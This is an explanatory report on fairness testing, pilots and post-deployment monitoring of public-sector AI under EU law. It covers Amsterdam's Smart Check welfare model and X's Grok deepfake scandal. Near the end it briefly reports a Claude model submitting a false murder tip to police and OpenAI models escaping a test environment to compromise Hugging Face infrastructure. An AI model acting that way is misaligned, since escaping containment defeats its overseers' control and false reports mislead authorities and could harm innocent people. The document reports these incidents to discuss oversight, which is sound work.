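The base rates may be biased, because they come from the judgements of the city's own staff. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch files, part of the difference in base rates may not be real. The three measures that count wrong flags cannot correct for this because they treat the investigators' verdicts as the truth, and only statistical parity does not use those verdicts.

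Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share, so that each group would carry the same burden of needless investigations. It rejected the false discovery rate as too concerned with efficiency. This was reasonable, since needless investigations were the harm the city most wanted to avoid. But a non-Dutch applicant with a flawless application could object that she is still more likely to be investigated than a Dutch applicant whose application is also flawless.

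A Dutch guideline for profiling algorithms, published in June 2026, starts from statistical parity, which it calls demographic parity. TNO's *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026) explains that if 10% of the population has a migration background, a similar proportion of the people an algorithm selects should have one too. An organisation that finds a significant deviation has to justify it or revise its approach. The first Smart Check model, with 53% against 35%, would have needed a very good justification. The guideline is voluntary and does not guarantee that an algorithm is lawful. It is practical, though, because an office can compare who gets flagged without first establishing which flags were wrong.

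### What the live pilot revealed

To reduce the bias, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had been worth investigating, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among cases with nothing to investigate, it did the opposite. In the reweighted data, a migration background was therefore less strongly associated with errors. In tests of the retrained model, the gap in false positive shares almost disappeared, and the model was 20% more accurate than case workers, so it seemed ready for real applicants.

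The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, though the city's register entry says April to July. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. This time it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, so both biases had reversed. It also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was no better than case workers at choosing which applications to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city government's head of social affairs, announced in late November that he was stopping the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

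The city would not have learned of the reversal from its tests, which had shown nearly equal treatment. But it could have found some of the other problems without a trial on real people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the model flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. That is unsurprising, since more than half of the training cases were worth investigating and far fewer real ones are. Anyone comparing the two figures could have foreseen the problem, and a higher threshold would have fixed it. The model was also harder on parents even before the reweighting, which made this worse, but the city had not compared how it treated applicants with and without children.

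Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. A threshold that is too low produces too many flags, but doesn't necessarily flag Dutch people more than others. The reweighting may have overshot because the applicants of summer 2023 differed from earlier ones. Investigators may have judged files differently once their verdicts had consequences. The new bias also ran in the same direction as the case workers' own, which may or may not be a coincidence. Chance could also explain part of the change, given the size of the pilot. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in nearly one pilot in five.

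The pilot's design made it harder to tell whether the model did worse than case workers. Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced screening by case workers, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the Pulitzer Center, a human reviewed the same applications. The register entry may reconcile these accounts, because it describes an employee who checked each application after the model had flagged it. This check is a useful safeguard but not an independent comparison, because the employee already knew that the model had flagged the application. If the city had randomly assigned half of the applications to the old process, it could have seen whether the model was any worse than its staff that summer.

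### What the participants concluded

People who worked on Smart Check or opposed it disagree about what its failure means. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents their disagreement as part of a larger dispute over whether careful development can make such systems acceptable, or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights however carefully they are built.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, did not think the results were a reason to scrap the model. He and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it, though he admitted that they could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city who had hoped the system would make checks fairer, now rules out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, finds the decision to stop hard to accept because the city went back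 to case workers whose bias it had measured. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had objected before the pilot began. He warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women, and he doubted that a city may use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do. He would rather have an algorithm that finds people entitled to welfare who do not apply. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, asked whether the money could have paid for staff to meet residents in person. She also thought the technical protocols had obscured political questions, such as when, if ever, profiling is justified.

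The pilot is good evidence that this version of Smart Check was not worth using. It provides little evidence on whether 12 more months would have produced a better one, and none on whether a city should profile its applicants. Berkers is right that the old process needed the same scrutiny, but that is a reason to correct the case workers' bias and does not make the model any better. De Zwart's objection did not depend on the results, so the city could have settled it before spending half a million euros.

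### A pilot with generative AI

A tool that writes text can fail in many more ways than Smart Check, which produced only a score. This is a reason to introduce such a tool in stages, starting with a small group of users and adding more only if nothing serious goes wrong. Neighbourhood teams in the Dutch city of Amersfoort planned to pilot one from May 2025. It turns audio recordings of intake interviews about social support and youth care into anonymised reports, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reporting assistant intake Wmo/Jugdwet*.

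The public register entry shows how little outsiders may learn about rights from a limited trial. It dates from April 2025, before the pilot was due to start, so it contains no results. It lists a DPIA but no human rights assessment, and it puts the tool under "other algorithms", whereas Smart Check counted as "impactful". Yet a report that leaves out what a parent said about a child's safety could matter as much as a wrong risk score. The city office, whose own tool is similar, would want to know whether people spoke less openly when they knew they were being recorded, how often staff corrected a report, and whether errors were more common for people with an accent. It would get at least some of these answers if the register required an update at the end of each pilot.

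### When the pilot itself does harm

The Participation Council's objection applies to every trial on real people. If a system may violate rights, testing it may violate them too, and a needless home visit affects a family the same way whether or not the city calls the system a pilot. The council also considered Smart Check disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. If the council was right, screening everyone this way would be unlawful even with an accurate model, so good pilot results could not have justified the project. The city must therefore answer the legal questions in the first section, such as whether a less intrusive method would work, before it starts a pilot.

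*Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) extends the criticism to EU law, arguing that the AI Act can be seen as a space for "perpetual experimentation". The phrase is a little unfair as a description of Article 60, which limits the length of tests and requires consent. It fits the informal pilots that cities run with finished products much better.

Supporters of pilots can answer that applicants already face errors under the existing process, and that a full launch without a pilot would expose far more of them to a faulty tool. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, told the journalists that finding a solution takes trial and error, adding, "You have to pay that cost." But applicants suffer most of the harm from trial and error, while the city gets most of the savings. A pilot is easier to justify if applicants have agreed to it, could benefit from the tool themselves, and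 are protected against the worst outcomes.

The Act's guarantees partly achieve this. The European Commission's *Recital 141* explains that real-world tests need them because of the possible consequences for individuals. But the reversibility rule covers only the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, not everything that follows from them. The office can quickly move a wrongly ranked file back to the top, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened while the file was waiting. Liability helps only people who find out that the tool caused their loss. The duty to stop the test depends on somebody noticing a serious incident, but a bias like Smart Check's becomes visible only when somebody compares the groups.

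Human checks can reduce the harm. In Amsterdam, one employee first looked at whether a flagged application really needed an investigation, a second investigated, and a third made the final decision. Some wrongly flagged applicants may therefore have faced only a short delay. The city also trained its staff not to trust the model too much, but the published figures do not show how many needless investigations these checks prevented.

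The city office could protect applicants better by increasing the stakes gradually. A pilot in three stages might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | What the office can learn | What applicants risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | The tool processes new applications for a month, but case workers do not see the output. | How often it omits decisive facts in current files, and for whom | Some loss of privacy |
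| Double reading | For 500 applicants who consent, one case worker uses the summary and another reads the whole file. The second one decides. | How far case workers rely on the summaries | A short delay |
| Limited use | Of 2,000 applicants who consent, chance assigns half to the tool and half to the old process. | Waiting times, complaints and wrong decisions, compared with the old process | A late payment |

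Amsterdam's pre-pilot resembled the silent run, but its live pilot went straight to full use on all incoming applications. Double reading is expensive because two people work on every file, but it is still the least expensive way to discover that case workers have stopped questioning the summaries.

Before the last stage, the office should write down what would make it stop the pilot. It might stop if applicants who write in a second language wait on average three days longer with the tool than without it, and check this every week. It could also guarantee that a case worker will read in full any application still waiting after ten days, whatever its rank. An applicant whose summary omits an eviction notice would then wait at most ten days for a full reading, even if nobody discovers the omission.

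## Monitoring after deployment

The city office's pilot covers a few thousand applications over a few months. Once the tool processes all 50,000 a year, rarer errors will appear, and at some point the provider will replace the model that the office tested. The AI Act therefore requires the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system to keep monitoring it and to report serious incidents.

For a tool like the city's, these duties start on 2 December 2027. A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives that date for Chapter III of the Act, which includes the deployer's duties. The rules on monitoring plans and incident reports are in a later chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, and Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk.

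### What the provider and the city must watch

Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, for example if the city's fraud unit feeds the summaries into its own software. In Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, this duty does not cover the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities, so providers may learn least about the systems that police use.

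The provider works from a written plan. The Commission had until February 2026 to adopt a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced that requirement with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before providers of Annex III systems need it.

A provider can notice problems that no single customer could. The city has 200 deaf applicants a year, but forty similar cities would have 8,000 between them. Pooling their results works only if the cities check summaries in the same way and send the results to the provider. Under Article 72, deployers only "may" supply data, so the city and the provider should agree in their contract on how summaries are checked and results are shared.

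Article 26 requires the city to monitor the tool according to the provider's instructions and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the city has reason to think that the tool poses a risk to rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. "Risk" here has a definition taken from EU product law, which covers only potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The Act does not specify how many late payments would meet that threshold.

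If the office can no longer sort applications without the tool, suspending the tool will delay payments, so managers will be slow to conclude that there is a risk. The office could have a few staff process a random 5% of applications without the tool. This would keep those staff in practice and give the office a permanent comparison with the tool, which Amsterdam's live pilot lacked.

### When a violation counts as a serious incident

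According to Freshfields, a law firm, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

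"Indirectly" matters for the city, because it means that a case worker's signature on the decision does not by itself rule out an incident.

Freshfields takes this from draft guidance that the European Commission published on 26 September 2025, eight weeks after the Act's deadline. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November. When the Commission proposed the Omnibus later in November, it still listed this guidance as in preparation.

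The other three outcomes have to be serious, but the entry on rights contains no such word. Read literally, it would cover a single small breach. It also requires a breach of EU law, which gives odd results for the city's tool:

- **A partner's psychiatric history appears in a summary for no reason.** This probably breaches EU data protection law, so it could be a serious incident even if only one case worker read it.
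- **People writing in a second language wait longer.** This could be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, which EU law forbids in social protection. The provider would have to report it.
- **Summaries leave out disabilities, and the money comes late.** The EU directive against disability discrimination covers work but not benefits. A provider could argue that it has broken only national law and need not report, although this harm is the gravest of the three. The duty to keep personal data accurate is probably the best answer to that argument.

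Providers and regulators need clear guidance on these cases, because the provider first decides whether it has anything to report, and deciding that it does amounts to admitting a probable breach of the law.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must also meet fixed time limits, which run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for it.

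| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | no separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that crosses borders and harms people's collective interests. If the provider had sold the same faulty tool to cities in several countries, it might therefore have two days instead of fifteen to report the problem.

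After reporting, the provider must investigate and correct the problem, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could destroy evidence. The market surveillance authority has seven days to act. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the people who were harmed.

Some companies already report incidents under other EU laws. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that in financial services, only incidents involving fundamental rights, such as discriminatory loan approvals and privacy violations, trigger an additional report under the AI Act.

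The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the company that developed the underlying model also sells the finished tool, it generally reports to the EU's AI Office, which passes the information to the authority in the country where the company or its legal representative is based. A report of a violation in a Spanish benefits office might therefore go to a regulator in Ireland. The new rule does not mention the regulator in the applicants' own country.

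### What equality and data protection bodies can do

When a market surveillance authority receives a report about rights, it must inform the national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Article 77 also lets these bodies ask for documents on their own initiative.

Under the original EU AI Act, public bodies that protect fundamental rights could demand documents themselves and only had to notify the market surveillance authority. The amended text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, requires them to go through that authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. Companies will get fewer overlapping requests, but an equality body must now wait for another regulator, and the text sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". The power now extends beyond the uses in Annex III,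 though this probably adds little because the Act requires little documentation for other systems.

If the documents aren't enough to establish whether a violation has occurred, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of a high-risk system, and the authority must closely involve the body in the test. An equality body could request a test that runs paired applications through the city's tool, which no applicant could arrange. But it first needs a reason to examine this tool among the thousands in use.

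### Where the signals come from

No single source of information will show the office everything that goes wrong.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which version wrote a summary, and whether anybody opened the full file | Facts that the summary left out |
| Spot checks | Omissions and false statements, for each group | Rare errors, and whatever the checkers overlook |
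| Complaints | Harms that nobody had listed | People who do not know what happened or are afraid to object |
| Appeals | Wrong refusals | Late payments, which leave no refusal to appeal against |
| Staff | Odd outputs and unofficial uses | Errors that staff have stopped looking for |
| Outside audits | Problems that the office would rather not see | Whatever changes after the audit |
| Incident databases | Failures of similar tools elsewhere | Harms that never became public |
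| Analysis of conversations | Uses that nobody planned | What happened to the applicant afterwards |

Appeals are the best of these for proving a decision wrong, but the office can misread them. If an applicant wins by sending a medical letter, the office may record the reason as "new evidence", even though the letter was in the original application and the summary left it out. For every successful appeal, the office should record whether the decisive fact was already in the file.

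Staff who report breaches have legal protection, because Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower rules to the AI Act.

Incident databases collect reports of failures from many organisations. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draw largely on news reports, so they cover many wrongful arrests and chatbot scandals but few delays in benefit payments. Neither can show how common a harm is, because entries may rise only because journalists have become more interested. The city would find them most useful as a source of things to check before launch and after each failure elsewhere. The Commission wants reporting under the Act to align with the OECD's work, and this alignment might eventually add cases that never made the news.

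Companies that run chatbots can also study how people use them without staff reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built by Anthropic. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, a model describes each group, and analysts see the descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Clio helped Anthropic find networks of accounts that produced spam through conversations that looked harmless individually. Google researchers later proposed a similar system, Urania (2025), with a mathematical guarantee that no single conversation noticeably changes the result.

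This kind of analysis, if the city's provider offered it, could reveal that case workers had begun asking whether applicants seemed honest. It would be much worse at finding disabilities left out of summaries, because a summary that omits one looks normal unless it is compared with the file. The minimum group size, which protects privacy by hiding small groups, might also hide the 200 deaf applicants.

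Such analysis can find harms that users do not complain about. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort people's beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so a company relying on ratings would have concluded that these conversations went well.

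### Why people harmed by AI seldom report it

Before an applicant can complain about the city's tool, she has to know that the office uses it, suspect that it made a mistake in her case, and find out where to go. She also has to believe that complaining is worth the trouble and will not count against her. Each of these conditions keeps some of the people who were harmed from complaining.

Suppose bad summaries delay payments to 300 people. If 60 of them know about the tool, 30 of those suspect it caused the delay, and six of those 30 complain, a manager could easily take six complaints from 50,000 applications as a sign of success.

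Comparing complaints between groups can be even more misleading. If people who write in a second language are half as likely as others to complain when harmed, equal complaint rates mean they are harmed twice as often.

From December 2027, the Act will make the first condition easier to meet. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But an applicant who is told that AI was used would still have to see the summary itself to learn that it left out her disability.

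Organisations can also complain on people's behalf, because Article 85 allows any person or legal entity with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to the market surveillance authority. An advice centre that helps fifty clients may notice a pattern that no single client could see. But the authority only has to take complaints into account in its general supervision, so a client still needs to appeal to get her money.

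### How many cases it takes to notice a doubled error rate

Because complaints are unreliable, the office should check a sample of summaries against the files. Suppose that in the pilot, 2% of summaries for second-language writers left out a decisive fact, and that an update then doubles this to 4%. Let p₀ be the old rate and p₁ the new one. If the office accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, the number of files it has to check is about

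n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)².

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With these rates, n = (0.230 + 0.165)² / 0.0004, or about 390 files. The office would expect 8 errors among them at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and would raise the alarm at 13.

About 1,000 applicants a year write in a second language, so the time this takes depends on how many of their files the office checks.

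| Error rate before and after | Files to check | Time if the office checks all of the group's files | Time if it checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 70 | 4 weeks | 8 months |
| 5% → 10% | 150 | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| 2% → 4% | 390 | 5 months | 4 years |
| 0.5% → 1% | 1,600 | 19 months | 16 years |

In the third row, even an office that checks one file in ten would need four years. By then, about 156 people in this group would have had a bad summary, twice as many as at the old rate. The required logs from the first years might also be gone.

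These figures apply only if the office knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate both rates from samples, it needs about 900 files from before the change and 900 from after. The task is harder still if checkers overlook half of the omissions.

The office can shorten the wait by checking more files from small groups than from everyone else, or by pooling results with other cities. With 8,000 deaf applicants across forty cities, a provider could collect 390 files in under three weeks. Waiting times are also much easier to monitor than omissions, because the office's computers already record them for every applicant. Staff can use waiting times to decide which files to read first, though not to determine what caused a delay.

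If staff raise the alarm whenever a week's results seem bad, there will be many false alarms. A running score avoids this. In the example, the office adds 0.69 for each faulty summary and subtracts 0.02 for each correct one, but never lets the score fall below zero. (These amounts come from the logarithms of 4/2 and 96/98, which measure how much more or less likely each result is if the error rate has doubled.) About 34 correct summaries cancel one error, so scattered errors stop affecting the score, while a cluster pushes it up to a limit the office set in advance.

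### Two months to find a false tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, reported that Claude had acted in unintended ways on a number of real websites.

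The tip was marked as spam, so it probably harmed nobody. If it had named an innocent person and a detective had believed it, two months would have been plenty of time for a search or an arrest. Anthropic was also much better placed to notice than most deployers, because it was running its own model and employs people who study how that model behaves, while a benefits office does neither.

This case shows a weakness in reporting deadlines. If a rule like Article 73 had applied, its 15 days would have started only when somebody noticed the tip, so a company could take two months to discover an incident and still report it on time. A single case cannot show how long such delays usually are, and the figures omit incidents that nobody discovers.

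Regulators have had similar trouble getting a complete picture of incidents at AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026), Commission officials said in July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

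By October, the incidents had become the first test of enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices (as summarised by Uuk). The first question suggests that the reports the Commission had received did not give a full count. Most of the incidents involve hacking, which leaves traces in somebody's computer system, and a regulator that struggles to count such incidents will find unfair summaries even harder to count.

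### Returning to the assessment

The office should replace the guesses in its original assessment with what it finds. Before launch, it thought that the tool might omit a decisive fact for between 50 and 2,500 applicants a year. If checkers find 4 such omissions in the first 500 randomly chosen files, the best estimate is 400 applicants a year, with a 95% range of roughly 110 to 1,000. The office would then know that the lowest part of its original range was wrong, and it could rate the likelihood again and reconsider its safeguards.

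HUDERIA calls this iterative review, and expects it to continue until the system's retirement. The Council of Europe describes changes that may call for a reassessment, in the system as well as in the world around it. For the city, they might look like this:

| Change | Example | What the office should redo |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The provider replaces the underlying model | Run the old files with known disabilities through it again |
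| Its connections | The fraud unit gets access to the summaries | List the rights at risk again, and ask whether to continue at all |
| The law | A new housing benefit has different conditions | Check which facts now count as decisive |
| The data | A new form drops the box for medical details | Test files in the new format |
| People's behaviour | Advice centres put "eviction" in every letter | Compare the ranking with the real urgency of a sample of cases |
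| A harmful event | A family loses its flat after a bad summary | Suspend the ranking and look for similar cases |

HUDERIA lets each organisation decide what triggers a review. That makes the method easy to adapt, but an office with no fixed trigger can keep postponing a review. It would do better to write down numerical thresholds, such as 13 errors in 390 files, and to schedule a yearly review as well, because some changes go unnoticed and Article 27 requires no routine review.

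A regulator can act if the office does not. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers fundamental rights must evaluate it, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system breaches the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days or less. If the company does not comply, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the system from the national market.

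Under Article 82, the authority can also require changes to systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. It must first consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights. A provider may therefore have to change a tool that has passed every required check if monitoring shows that it disadvantages disabled applicants.

Withdrawing the tool prevents new errors but does not help people who have already received too little or waited too long. HUDERIA ranks responses in order of preference, from avoiding harm to mitigating it, restoring people to their earlier situation and, last, compensating them. The last two become relevant after launch, and both require the office to find the people affected. To do this, it must know which version of the tool summarised each application and what the summary said. Six months of logs may not go back far enough. The office has to store the applications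 anyway, so it could keep each summary and the version number in the applicant's file, where a case worker who reopens the case will see them.

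## Outside review of assessments, and the Grok case

Assessors usually work for the organisation that makes the system or wants to use it, so they have reasons to find its risks acceptable. The city office must send the results of its FRIA to a regulator, but nobody has to check them before launch. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, sets stricter rules for the largest online platforms and search engines. Outsiders audit these companies' assessments, the public can read them, and the European Commission can fine a company whose assessment is inadequate.

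### How the Digital Services Act checks assessments

The strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. The process works as follows:

1. At least once a year, the company assesses the "systemic risks" of its service. Article 34 includes negative effects on fundamental rights among these, along with illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors.
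2. The company makes an extra assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
3. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks (Article 35).
4. An independent auditor checks each year whether the company has met its duties.
5. The company publishes the assessment and the audit, but may remove confidential information.
6. The Commission can demand internal documents, investigate, and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

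The company still has a lot of influence over this process. It chooses and pays the auditor, and it is the first to judge whether a new feature is critical enough for an extra assessment. It also doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch.

Auditors sometimes contradict their clients. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would push people towards less safe sites and create privacy risks for adults. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The auditor was evidently independent enough to object, but Pornhub had not changed its position a year after the first bad rating.

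### What happened on X

Grok is an AI chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk's social network X has used it since 2024 to let people generate text and images, among other things, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The European Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September 2025, according to its press release, reprinted by IT-Online.

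On 29 December 2025, X offered its users a feature that altered real photographs, according to an article from The Independent on Newswav. People used it to edit photographs of others to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual positions. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that somebody turned a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Another image showed Sweden's deputy prime minister.

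X first addressed its users' conduct, warning at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, X restricted the feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it but did not stop the abuse. On 14 January, 16 days after the launch, X added technical limits on undressing people.

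By then, the images had spread. On 15 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, the image often remained available at its own web address.

### How many images there were

Two organisations estimated the scale. The New York Times (2026) reviewed Grok's posts, and CCDH extrapolated from a sample.

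| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 9 days | 11 days |
| What it counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of Grok's images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH put the number of images showing women at almost two million.

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* explains how CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images Grok had made. The group sampled 20,000 of Grok's roughly 4.6 million images, and an AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million.

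The figure for children is much less certain. CCDH estimated 23,338 sexualised images of minors, which at the same scale implies only about 101 in the sample. Even if the software judged every person's age correctly, sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 19,000 and 28,000. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* adds that CCDH did not see the original photographs or the prompts and did not determine whether the people shown had consented. Some adults may have edited pictures of themselves, so 3 million is not a count of violations. One person may also appear in many images. These doubts affect only the size of the scandal, since even a small fraction of these totals would be a very large number of abusive images.

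### What X had assessed

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined three of X's annual risk assessments and found that none mentioned Grok. One called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item". Their discussion of protecting minors mostly covered age checks and controls on children's access to the platform. That approach could not have revealed a danger to a child who had never used X and whose photograph someone else had posted.

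Vergnolle examined the legal and technical connections between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system that the assessment should have included. X might argue that Grok is a separate service, so an assessment of X need not cover it. Vergnolle's conclusion is one scholar's reading of the law, and the Commission has yet to rule on the question. If companies can leave out whatever they regard as separate, they can avoid assessing their newest and least understood features.

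### The investigations so far

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal case on 26 January, four weeks after the launch. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and mitigated the risks of adding Grok, and whether it carried out the required extra assessment and sent it to the Commission before deployment. According to PPC Land, X would have infringed provisions including Articles 34 and 35 if the allegations are proven. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not decided the case.

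Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States also started investigations. The British regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. Ofcom was still reporting on its investigation in October, in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

The EU had already fined X €120 million under the DSA in December 2025, for other breaches. According to eucrim, these included an inadequate public archive of advertisements and a failure to give researchers effective access to public data. Researchers' access matters for the Grok case too, because outsiders without data can check very little of what a company writes about its own risks. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU accepted X's proposed measures to end the infringements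 in July 2026. X is still challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced that it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Which step could have foreseen the harm

Almost any of the methods in the earlier sections would have identified this harm if someone had applied it to the new feature. "Nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs, had existed for years, and websites already hosted large collections of sexualised deepfakes. An assessor listing harms only needed to ask whether users would try the same thing with Grok. The rights at stake are also well known, and include dignity, privacy and the rights of the child.

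The assessor could have rated the severity without knowing how likely the harm was. The harm is grave, it can reach anyone whose photograph is online, and it is hard to reverse because a victim cannot withdraw an image once strangers have copied it. Under a rule that puts severity first, X would have needed strong safeguards before launch, even if it expected abuse to be rare.

Red-teamers could have tried the feature on photographs of consenting adults in an afternoon. A small pilot would also have revealed the harm, because it was so common. If pilot users had made the same kinds of request as the public did in those 11 days, ten images would almost certainly have included a sexualised one. About 600 images would have given a 95% chance of at least one sexualised image of a child. Pilot users who know the company is watching may behave better than the public, but they would have to behave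 much better to hide a rate of 65%.

The AI Act's duties would have helped little. A photo editor for the general public is not among the high-risk uses in Annex III, so nobody would have had to carry out a FRIA. The harm is also outside the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess. The DSA, by contrast, required somebody to assess this harm in advance.

It is harder to say whether X failed to foresee the harm or foresaw it and went ahead. X's assessors may have thought of abusive images as something hostile users bring to the platform, and may never have spoken to the people who built Grok's features. Large organisations often divide responsibility like this. Scott and Jahangir's account of X's 2026 assessment partly fits this explanation. X acknowledges in the assessment that AI can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but treats this mostly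 as a risk from content made elsewhere.

By the time of that assessment, however, it was widely known where the images had come from, so ignorance cannot explain the omission. Other evidence suggests that preventing such harm was a low priority. Vergnolle cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. Its makers advertised its "spicy" mode as giving users more creative freedom. Vergnolle concludes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value".

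Le Monde reported in March 2026 that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value. That is only a suspicion, and outsiders cannot know what X's managers expected in December 2025. But the harm was so easy to foresee that a lack of foresight poorly explains the company's choices, particularly after the first images appeared. Better forecasting methods would probably not have prevented the harm. X needed either managers willing to delay the feature or an outsider with the power to force a delay.

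### The nudification ban

The EU has since banned AI systems that produce such images. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

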